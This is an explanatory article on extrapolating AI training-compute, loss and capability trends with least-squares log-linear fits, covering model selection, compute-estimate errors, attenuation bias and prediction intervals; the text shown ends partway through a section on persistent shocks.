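# Extrapolating AI compute and loss trends with least squares: how far the forecasts hold

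## What a log-linear trend is and how AI forecasts use it

A log-linear trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of a quantity's values. Forecasters use such lines to project past AI progress into the future. The quantity is often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It can also be the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text (lower is better), or some measure of what the trained model can do. Forecasters convert the data to logarithms, fit a straight line by ordinary least squares (OLS), and read the line's value at a later date or a larger scale. The last step is risky because a good fit to past data does not guarantee that the trend will continue.

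### Logarithms, slopes and doubling times

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year traces an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 10,000 is 4, so a tenfold increase always adds exactly one, wherever it starts. Suppose the largest training run in some year uses 10^20 FLOP and the figure quadruples annually. The next three years bring 4 × 10^20, 1.6 × 10^21 and 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The four logarithms are 20.00, 20.60, 21.20 and 21.81: equal steps, apart from rounding, and therefore a straight line. In symbols, if compute starts at $C_0$ and multiplies by $g$ each year, then

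$$C(t) = C_0\, g^{t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log_{10} C(t) = \log_{10} C_0 + t \log_{10} g.$$

The slope of the line is $\log_{10} g$, in orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For example, a slope of 0.623 means growth of $10^{0.623}$, or 4.2x per year. A doubling adds $\log_{10} 2 = 0.301$ to the logarithm, so at this slope it takes 0.301 / 0.623 = 0.483 years, about 5.8 months.

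The same rate can sound fast or slow depending on the unit. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives most of its rates in all three units. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives only a doubling time for the length of task that AI agents can complete. This can be converted to the other two units with the arithmetic above.

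| Quantity | Growth rate | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4.2x per year | 0.623 | 5.8 months |
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5x per year | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI) | 2.5x per year | 0.40 | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49x per year | 0.17 | 1.7 years |
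| Length of task completed, 2019 to 2025 (METR) | 3.3x per year | 0.52 | 7 months |

### What least squares minimises

Real models scatter around any line. The vertical distance from a data point to the line is its residual, and OLS picks the slope $m$ and intercept $c$ that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible:

$$S(m,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - m x_i - c)^2.$$

Here $x_i$ might be the release date of model $i$ and $y_i$ the logarithm of its training compute. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages, the solution is

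$$\hat{m} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad \hat{c} = \bar{y} - \hat{m}\,\bar{x}.$$

This doesn't require a computer, which helps explain why the method spread early. In *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, Altmann (2024) notes that seismologists were already fitting their magnitude law this way in the 1940s.

Least squares squares each model's distance from the line, so a model one order of magnitude off adds as much to the sum as a hundred models that are each a tenth of an order off. On the raw scale, a 10% miss on a run of 10^26 FLOP is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred thousand times the whole of a 10^20 run, so a fit to raw values would depend almost entirely on the few largest models. On the logarithmic scale, a miss by a factor of two counts the same at either end. If the scatter is symmetric in logarithms, converting the line back to FLOP gives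 the median model's compute, not the average, which is higher. Zero has no logarithm, so a fit to the logarithms of task scores leaves out any model that fails every task.

### Three kinds of fit, and how forecasters chain them

AI forecasts rest on three relations: training compute against calendar time, loss against training compute, and capability against calendar time.

A plot of compute against time needs a log scale only on the vertical axis. Epoch AI fitted a line to such a plot for 428 notable models released since 2010 and found that compute grew 4.7x per year, with a 90% interval from 4.3x to 5.2x (the headline above the same chart gives 4.4x). Small differences in the annual rate compound, so over five years the lower figure gives growth of about 1,500x and the upper about 3,800x.

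Plots of loss against compute use logarithms on both axes because the relationship is usually modeled as a power law, $L = A\,C^{-b}$, which becomes the straight line $\log L = \log A - b \log C$. The equation doesn't include time, so its slope doesn't give a doubling time. With an invented exponent of $b = 0.05$, ten times the compute multiplies loss by 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Strictly, the straight line describes only the part of the loss above its irreducible floor. Researchers also train a series of models of increasing size to produce the data, rather than collecting it from companies' releases. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimated their curve on models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), checked it on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept a 268-million-parameter model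 for the final test.

Plotting capability against time takes more preparation. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human experts attempt each task, mostly in software, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. A logistic (S-shaped) curve is then fitted for each AI model, relating its chance of success to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon, and the logarithm of that horizon is plotted against the model's release date. Each point on the trend is therefore itself the result of a fit. The horizon doubled every seven months, and METR extended this trend to predict that, in under five years, agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

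Some capability scales need no logarithm. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the frontier score has risen in a roughly straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. These slopes cannot be compared with a growth rate in compute, because a one-point gain does not represent multiplication by a fixed factor.

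A forecaster can predict capability from the date with a direct fit, or with a chain of fits from date to compute, compute to loss, and loss to capability. Each link in a chain takes the previous forecast as its input, including its errors. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow by 2.5 orders of magnitude in four years (about 4.2x per year), and has fitted a line on which the time horizon rises 0.8 orders of magnitude for each order of compute. The forecaster would then predict a horizon 100 times longer. If compute grows by only 2.0 orders, the true increase is 40 times, so the forecast is 2.5 times too high even if the second line is correct. If the second slope is also wrong, and is really 0.6, the true increase is 16 times and the forecast is more than six times too high. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but forecasters should not rely on this.

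An extra step can still reduce a forecast's error when the intermediate quantity is less noisy than the final one. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score on 38 models, each time fitting earlier models and predicting later ones. Predicting the score directly from release date gave a typical (root-mean-square) error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding Elo, a rating built from users' preferences between pairs of answers, as an intermediate step cut the error to 9.5 points, and using a single number that summarises many benchmarks instead cut it to 8.2. Predicting directly from compute gave an error of 11.9 points, which the benchmark summary reduced to 10.5 and Elo raised to 19.7. Each error figure was based on only a handful of leading models, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.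 The last step in all six methods was an S-shaped curve, which can also hide errors from earlier steps where it flattens. A one-unit error in the curve's input moves a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%.

A link between two measures may not hold in new cases. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they share the same pretraining data, but the data differ across companies and years. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an extreme case for a chain from Epoch's index to METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the chained task lengths were 33 times those that OpenAI reported from its internal work and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap exists because benchmark tasks are tidier than the work inside a company, but a forecaster who uses the chained result as an estimate for real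 work will be off by the full gap.

### What the method assumes

OLS produces a line from almost any data. The line supports a forecast, with error bars that mean something, under four conditions:

- The relation is straight on the chosen axes. If it bends, the line drifts further from the truth the further it extends.
- Errors are multiplicative and have a constant spread, so that a miss by a factor of two is as likely at 10^20 FLOP as at 10^26. If the spread varies, noisy points pull on the line as hard as precise ones and the prediction interval has the wrong width.
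- Residuals are independent of one another. If neighbouring points err together, as models built on the same hardware may, the fit counts the same information several times and understates its error.
- The predictor, on the horizontal axis, has no measurement error. If it has random error, the fitted slope is too flat.

It is hard to tell whether a trend is straight over a short range, because any smooth curve looks straight up close. Altmann reports a rule of thumb that a power law should hold over more than two orders of magnitude before anyone believes it. He also recommends looking for trends in the residuals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats systematic residuals as a possible sign of a missed regime change, an effect of the mix of training data or an artefact of the training method. Standard error bars don't account for these problems.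 For example, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows the uncertainty of a loss forecast widening with logarithmic distance from the fitted runs, but the band assumes that the power law and its floor are right.

Loss experiments can easily break the condition of constant spread. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. In the experiments of Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could see no law to fit when they tried 4 settings per model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Poor tuning only raises the loss, and raises it most for small models, so the fitted line slopes down too steeply and the forecast for large models is too optimistic.

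Errors in the predictor matter more in some fits than in others. Release dates are known to the day. Compute estimates for other companies' models are inexact, but in a fit against time they sit on the vertical axis, where unbiased noise adds scatter without tilting the line. Epoch AI states that it assumes its estimates are unbiased. Time horizons are more vulnerable to predictor error, because human task length is the predictor in each model's logistic curve, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected,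 because on a log scale a constant factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and the reanalysis could not rule out one possible source of such an error, which is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

A high R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, does not settle these questions. Altmann points out that visibly curved data can produce a high R², and that a confidence interval should contain the true slope only if the assumed model generated the data. A low R² does not rule out a trend either. The compute regression on 428 models has an R² of 0.60 but still gives a fairly narrow interval for the slope because it has so many points.

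### Outlier or regime change

An outlier is a point far from the line that fits the other points. A regime change is a lasting shift in the slope or level of the trend. When an unusual model first appears, it can be impossible to tell whether it is an outlier or the start of a regime change.

In an invented six-year series, the base-10 logarithms of the compute used in each year's largest training run are 20.0, 20.5, 21.0, 21.5, 22.0 and 23.5. The first five points lie on a line with a slope of 0.5 per year, and the sixth is an order of magnitude above that line.

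| Reading of year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier: the old line resumes | 23.0 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| Regime change in level: old slope, one order higher | 24.0 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| Regime change in slope: 1.5 orders a year from year 5 | 25.0 | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| OLS line through all six points | 23.7 | 24.3 | 25.6 |

Both regime-change readings fit all six points exactly, while the outlier reading fits the first five exactly and treats the sixth as an exception. By year 10 the three forecasts differ by up to a factor of 100,000. The OLS line has an R² of 0.94, but its year 7 value differs from all three forecasts because the line is a compromise between five points on one trend and a sixth that may or may not belong to another. In this example without scatter, the seventh point would show which reading is right. With realistic scatter it might not. A value of 23.5 in year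 7, for example, falls halfway between a return to the old line and a permanent step up, so the forecaster would have to wait for more data.

In *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI used about ten times as many models as OpenAI had in 2018 and estimated that compute doubled about every 6 months, rather than every 3.4. It also described a group of models that broke away from the main trend around 2015 and 2016. Large corporations built these models with two to three orders of magnitude more compute than other models of the same year, and the group's compute doubled roughly every 10 months instead of every 6. To check whether the group was a new trend or noise, Epoch AI moved the threshold for "large-scale" and found that the group's trend changed very little. This is fairly weak evidence of a new trend, since picking the highest points in any scattered cloud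 yields a group that sits above the rest. Epoch AI also said it was hard to be certain without more data.

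## Choosing which models and compute estimates go into the fit

A forecaster's choice of which models to include when fitting compute against time often changes the slope by more than the reported uncertainty. Many compute figures are outside estimates, some of which could be wrong by a factor of 30, and many recent models have no figure at all.

### What each selection rule does to the slope

In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted log-linear trends to several subsets of its database, which then held compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010. A model counts as notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art benchmark result, historical importance or heavy use in a product. Epoch AI calculated 90% intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to many random resamples of the same models.

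| Models in the fit | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models (running top ten by compute) | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models, Epoch AI's earlier definition | from 2010 | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Frontier language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
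| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta AI's top models | from July 2015 | 7x | 5x to 10x |

The second and third rows use the same database and years, and differ only in the definition of "frontier". Under the earlier definition, a model qualified if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. The two intervals don't overlap. Over five years, growth of 5.3x per year yields six times as much compute as growth of 3.7x, while the two ends of the 5.3x interval yield amounts that differ by only a factor of 2.1. Bootstrapping doesn't capture the uncertainty from choosing a definition, because every resample contains only models that already met it.

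Epoch AI switched to the running top ten because it was less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute. Any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gave a slope between 5.15x and 5.44x. Epoch AI now counts only the top five as frontier models, down from ten in an earlier version of the same page, but this change probably has little effect on the slope.

Language models had a much steeper slope because they started far below the largest AI systems and then caught up. The growth in any group's compute equals the frontier's growth multiplied by the group's growth relative to the frontier. In Epoch AI's current list, OpenAI's GPT-1 (June 2018) used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/480 as much as ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition model released a month earlier. Two years later GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than any earlier model on the list. The increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3 was about 17,000x,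 which is the frontier's 36x growth multiplied by 480x from catching up.

Language models can grow faster than the frontier only until they catch up with it, because after that they are the frontier. Extending the 9.5x per year trend for five years from that point gives 25 times more compute than extending a 5x trend. Epoch AI found a bend around mid-2020 in the series of the ten largest language models, with growth of about 10x per year over the whole period and 5.0x after the bend. Most of the apparent advantage of language models was therefore temporary, though Epoch AI thought the evidence was also consistent with growth of up to 7x.

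The start date also affects the fit. Epoch AI began the language series in June 2017, when the Transformer appeared, because it had only 21 earlier estimates. This excludes Google's translation system GNMT, which used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in September 2016 and would have been a high point near the left end of the line.

A fit to all notable models uses the most data, but the mix of models changes over time. Epoch AI's current list has six models from 2023 that used less than 10^20 FLOP and none from 2024 or 2025. People surely still train small models, so probably fewer of them are being noticed and documented. In separate projections, Epoch AI warned that at compute thresholds well below the frontier, the true number of published models could easily be 4x higher than its counts. Missing small models at the recent end of the data makes the fitted line steeper. This may partly explain why Epoch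 AI's slope for notable models rose from 4.1x in the 2024 study to 4.7x in its later regression, although a real acceleration would have the same effect.

A rule that admits only record-setters leaves very few points. The current list has ten, from GPT-3 in May 2020 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. An OLS line through them rises 4.8x per year, with a conventional 90% interval of 3.8x to 6.0x. The rule also favours overestimates. If two models used the same compute, the one with the higher estimate gets the record, and an inflated record can keep later models out of the sample. *Measurement errors and scaling relations in astrophysics* (Andreon and Hurn, 2012) describes a similar effect in astronomy. Telescopes detect bright galaxy clusters more easily, so sampled clusters are brighter on average than the whole population at the same temperature. Top-ten rules also favour overestimates, but less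 severely.

Restricting the fit to one company removes differences between companies but makes the intervals much wider. The result also depends on which of the company's models are included. Using only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, Epoch AI got growth of 10.9x per year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x, compared with 5.3x for a broader set of OpenAI's top models. It reasonably preferred the broader set, since five points can't support much of a conclusion and the GPT series includes the catch-up period.

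Epoch AI's current estimate, from its November 2026 update, is that compute for frontier language models grows 5x per year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This estimate uses the top-five rule, but fitting all notable models or only record-setters gives similar slopes of 4.7x and 4.8x. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three fits include the same few very large models and share any errors in their compute estimates.

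### Estimating compute that developers don't publish

When a developer reports training compute, Epoch AI enters the reported number. Otherwise it has to estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes three methods:

- Counting operations. A model does about 2 operations per parameter to process one token (a word or part of a word), and about twice as many again to learn from it. Training a standard language model therefore takes about $C \approx 6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. For the original Transformer, Epoch AI instead added up the layers and got 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the first step. Multiplying by 3, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.
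- Multiplying hardware by time. This takes the number of chips, the length of the run, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved in practice. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.
- Working backwards from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves of score against compute for models with known compute, then reads off the compute that would match another model's scores.

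Epoch AI prefers counting operations where it has the details, because hardware-based estimates usually need a guess about utilisation. Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% for large runs, so a wrong guess changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. Other missing details can matter more. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported one week on one V100 but not the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

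The benchmark method is the weakest of the three for trend fitting. If training methods improve, a new model scores higher with the same compute, so the method overestimates its compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also advises excluding these estimates from studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates were derived from those scores. The problem affects the models people most want to know about, since Epoch AI's count of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP used benchmark scores for those without reported details.

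Epoch AI labels each database entry "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning the true value should have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively. The label reflects whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is most uncertain, so the compute estimate is sometimes more precise than the label implies. GPT-4's compute estimate is itself speculative, because Epoch AI based it on secondhand reports about the hardware and training duration. Its listed value of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The top of that range is above the estimate for Grok 4, which was released more than two years later.

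These errors indicate how much a record-setters rule can inflate the data. If two models used the same compute and the rule picks the one with the higher estimate, that estimate will typically be 1.5 times too high when both are labeled "Confident" and 3.2 times too high when both are "Speculative", assuming the errors are independent and roughly normal in logarithms. If the records moved from "Confident" to "Speculative" over five years, true growth of 5x per year would show up as about 5.9x. This is an extreme case, since the leading models rarely have equal compute.

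### When compute is the predictor

Random errors in compute don't tilt a fit against time, but they do flatten the slope of a fit of capability or loss against compute. The reason is visible in the OLS formula, which divides the covariance of $x$ and $y$ by the variance of $x$. Suppose the true relation has slope $m$, and the recorded log compute equals the true value $x$ plus an independent random error $u$. The error leaves the covariance at $m\,\mathrm{var}(x)$ on average, but increases the variance in the denominator:

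$$\hat{m} \approx m\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\mathrm{var}(u)}.$$

Statisticians call this attenuation bias. More data doesn't fix it but only narrows the ordinary confidence interval around the wrong slope. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's confidence levels, again assuming normally distributed errors in logarithms.

| Confidence level | Standard deviation of error (orders of magnitude) | Slope kept if true log compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 | Slope kept if it has a standard deviation of 0.5 |
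|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 0.29 | 96% | 75% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 0.61 | 86% | 40% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 0.91 | 73% | 23% |

A fit can be reliable even with fairly bad compute estimates if the sample covers a wide range of compute, but usually not if it includes only recent frontier models, which are close together in compute. Restricting the data to "comparable" models can therefore make the fit less reliable.

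The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plotted METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates and found a slope of 0.694, so ten times the compute goes with about five times the task length ($10^{0.694} \approx 5$). If the true log compute of those models had a standard deviation of 1.5 and all the estimates were "Likely", the underlying slope would be about 0.81, and ten times the compute would go with 6.4 times the task length. The forecast for a model with 100 times the compute would rise from 24 to 41 times the task length.

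Andreon and Hurn give a correction for attenuation, which subtracts the average error variance from the observed variance of $x$ before dividing the covariance by it. This requires knowing how large the errors are, and it doesn't deal with outliers or selection effects. The uncorrected, flatter slope is better for predicting the time horizon of another model from the same population with an equally noisy compute estimate, because an unusually high estimate is probably too high. But forecasters typically plug in a hypothetical future amount of compute, which has no estimation error, so they need the corrected slope.

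Errors in the predictor barely flatten the fitted slope when the predictor is release date. Even if the recorded dates had errors with a standard deviation of one month, the fitted slope for models spread evenly over five years would be 99.7% of the true slope.

### Errors that grow with time

In a fit against time, errors that drift are more worrying than random errors. If compute estimates drift from accurate at the start of a five-year series to three times too high at the end, the drift adds 0.095 orders of magnitude per year to the slope. True growth of 4x per year would then look like 5x. The residuals might not show the problem, because the scatter around the line could be no larger than usual.

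Compute estimates could plausibly drift in either direction. Improving efficiency pushes benchmark-based estimates up, as described above. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that outsiders had generally overestimated the training compute of its Claude models. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, responded by halving his guess of the hardware time behind some of those models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

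Compute estimates can also be too low because they miss a growing part of training. Reasoning models go through an extra stage of training after the initial stage on text. Epoch AI estimated that this extra stage probably used under 10% as much compute as the initial stage for an early reasoning model, but that its compute had since grown about 10x every three to five months. At that pace, it would match the initial stage in under half a year. Even if it took two years to grow from 10% to 100% of the initial stage, leaving it out would make true growth of 5x per year look like 3.7x. Epoch AI's database includes initial training in the total and records fine-tuning separately, so how a developer describes the extra stage can affect whether its compute is counted.

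### Missing models and mismatched samples

Companies often keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and a regression can only use models with a compute figure. Epoch AI's list of notable models, for example, has no entry for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. The missing models come from a few leading companies, so they clearly aren't a random sample, and leaving them out can bias the fit as well as make it less precise. The direction of the bias depends on whether the missing models used more or less compute than the line predicts, which outsiders mostly don't know.

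The recent end of the trend is hard to check. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown 5x per year from July 2025, it would have reached roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP by early November 2026. The public data include no run that large, which could mean that growth slowed or only that nobody disclosed one.

Company spending is one possible substitute. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's compute spending grew 3x per year. But this spending also covers serving users and running experiments, so it can grow much faster or slower than a company's largest training run.

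Missing data can also make trends inconsistent with one another. Epoch AI used 63 frontier models released since 2018 to split the growth of training compute into three components. It excluded models fine-tuned from an existing one and fitted a separate log-linear trend to each component.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
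| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

The growth rates of the three components multiply to 3.65x per year, while the direct estimate is 4.17x. Over five years, this gap grows to a factor of 1.9. Epoch AI attributes it to different models lacking different pieces of data, so that each line is fitted to a slightly different sample. If every model had all the data, the OLS slopes of the logged components would add up exactly to the slope of their logged product. When Epoch AI multiplied the three components for each model that had all of them and fitted the product, it got 4.27x, which is close to the direct estimate. The breakdown also leaves out utilisation, which rose about 1.1x per year among the 22 models with data, but the 4.27x figure leaves it out too, so missing data seems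 like the better explanation for the gap.

The component slopes also depend on the selection rule. Starting the fit in 2017 instead of 2018 raises growth in computing power per chip from 1.4x to 1.6x. For training time, Epoch AI found growth of 1.4x per year among frontier language models since 2020, lower than the 1.53x above. A forecaster who builds a compute trend from separately published components should therefore check that the components cover the same models and years, and compare the product of their growth rates with a direct fit.

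The breakdown is still useful for finding limits that a single trend line doesn't show. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier language models to reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 4.17x to about 2.7x per year, though companies could make up some of the difference by using more chips.

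## Fitting the line and computing how the error grows with distance

Once a forecaster has chosen the models and compute estimates, the fit takes a few lines of arithmetic, and least squares also gives a margin of error for the forecast. If the assumptions of least squares hold, this margin grows surprisingly slowly as the forecast reaches further ahead. But it can be dozens of times larger if each year's deviation from the trend carries over into later years. Ten data points are usually too few to show which case applies.

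### The prediction interval

The fitted slope $\hat{m}$ and intercept $\hat{c}$ give a forecast of $\hat{y}^* = \hat{c} + \hat{m}x^*$ for a new date $x^*$. For $n$ observations, write $S_{xx} = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$ for the spread of the dates, which is the denominator of the OLS slope. The residual spread $s$ comes from dividing the sum of squared residuals by $n-2$ and taking the square root. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, gives the variance of the error in forecasting a single new observation:

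$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^*-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}\right).$$

The 1 represents the scatter of the new observation, which more past data cannot reduce. The $1/n$ is the uncertainty in the height of the line at $\bar{x}$, the middle of the data. The last term comes from uncertainty in the slope. An error in the slope tilts the line around $\bar{x}$, so the resulting forecast error grows in proportion to the distance from $\bar{x}$, not from the latest point. A 95% prediction interval extends $t$ times the square root of this variance on either side of the forecast. The value of $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom, and is larger than the normal distribution's 1.96 because $s$ is an estimate.

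An example with ten yearly observations of log compute, in years 1 to 10, has $\bar{x} = 5.5$, $S_{xx} = 82.5$ and $t = 2.306$. The slope is 0.623 (4.2x per year), and the residual spread is 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two.

| Date of forecast | Sum in the brackets | Standard error (orders of magnitude) | 95% interval for the line itself | 95% interval for a new observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
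| Middle of the data | 1 + 0.1 + 0 | 0.31 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 5.3 |
| 1 year past the data | 1 + 0.1 + 0.37 | 0.36 | factor of 3.0 | factor of 7 |
| 5 years past | 1 + 0.1 + 1.09 | 0.44 | factor of 5.7 | factor of 11 |
| 10 years past | 1 + 0.1 + 2.55 | 0.57 | factor of 13 | factor of 21 |

To get the interval, divide and multiply the forecast by the factor for that year. If the line passes through 10^25 FLOP in year 10, the forecast for year 15 is 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, with an interval from 1.2 × 10^27 to 1.4 × 10^29. At 4.2x per year, compute grows by a factor of 11 in only about 1.6 years.

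The fourth column omits the leading 1, so it covers uncertainty about the line's position, not about where a new model will fall. The uncertainty band in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* is narrower in the same way, because it covers the mean of the log excess loss.

Between one and ten years past the data, the interval widens from a factor of 7 to a factor of 21, while the central forecast rises about 400,000-fold. So if the assumptions hold, distance alone adds fairly little uncertainty. Four independent observations a year instead of one would cut the five-year factor from 11 to 4.9, but even unlimited data would leave a factor of 3.9, because the new observation would still scatter around the line.

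A shorter record widens the interval much more. With only the last five points and the same scatter, $S_{xx}$ falls to 10, $t$ rises to 3.18, and the five-year interval becomes a factor of about 230. A forecaster who discards early data because the slope seems to have changed gets this wider interval, even if discarding them is correct.

Penn State requires a straight trend, independent and normal errors of constant spread, and an $x^*$ within the scope of the model. An extrapolated $x^*$ is within scope only if the line continues that far, which we can't establish from the data. Normality matters more for predicting a single new observation than for estimating the line, because averaging over many points reduces the effect of non-normal errors on the line but not on a single observation.

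freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error in a time-series forecast: random individual errors, random estimates of the parameters, uncertainty about settings such as the number of terms, doubt about whether the model suited the past, and doubt about whether it will suit the future. The OLS formula covers only the first two. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, likewise warned that intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts usually do worse than the fit to past data suggests. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* puts a number on the problem for one family of time-series models, exponential smoothing: nominal 95% intervals may contain only 71% to 87% of the held-out values. Those models differ from a straight line, so the figures don't transfer directly, but I see no reason for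 trend lines to be exempt.

### How much each observation moves the forecast

The forecast is a weighted sum of the observations, and the weights show which of them matter. Lourie and colleagues work this out for fits of log loss against log scale, but the algebra is the same for any straight line. The deviations $x_j - \bar{x}$ sum to zero, so $\bar{y}$ drops out of the slope formula and leaves

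$$\hat{m} = \sum_j \frac{x_j-\bar{x}}{S_{xx}}\, y_j.$$

The forecast equals $\bar{y} + \hat{m}(x^*-\bar{x})$, and $\bar{y}$ gives each observation a weight of $1/n$. Substituting,

$$\hat{y}^* = \sum_j h_j\, y_j, \qquad h_j = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^*-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{S_{xx}}.$$

This $h_j$ is the forecast weight of observation $j$. If observation $j$ changes by $\epsilon$, the forecast changes by $h_j\epsilon$. Lourie and colleagues call this weight leverage, a word many textbooks use only for an observation's weight in its own fitted value.

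| Date of forecast | Weight of year 1 | Weight of year 4 | Weight of year 7 | Weight of year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year past the data | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 years past | −0.42 | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 10 years past | −0.69 | −0.16 | 0.36 | 0.89 |

The ten weights sum to one. Early observations have negative weights because raising them flattens the line and so lowers the forecast. Observations near the middle barely change the slope. If the last observation were ten times too high, the five-year forecast would rise about fourfold. Beyond twelve years, the last observation's weight exceeds one, so the forecast amplifies any error in it.

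The variance formula also follows from the weights. If the observations have independent errors with variance $s^2$, the variance of the line's value at $x^*$ is $s^2\sum_j h_j^2$. The cross terms in the sum cancel, leaving $1/n + (x^*-\bar{x})^2/S_{xx}$. Adding $s^2$ for the new observation gives the full formula. In the five-year forecast, the first and last observations together contribute 47% of the line's variance.

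Lourie and colleagues note that when data are equally spaced, the spacing cancels out of the forecast weights. Ten monthly observations give a five-month forecast the same weights as ten yearly observations give a five-year forecast. A horizon of "five years ahead" therefore means little unless the forecaster also states how many years the data cover.

### When shocks persist

All of these intervals assume that one year's deviation from the line is unrelated to the next year's. That is plausible if the deviation came from a bad compute estimate, but much less plausible if it came from a company building an unusually large data centre, which will still be there next year.

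The simplest model of lasting shocks is a random walk with drift. Each year's value is last year's value plus a constant growth term $\mu$ plus a new shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

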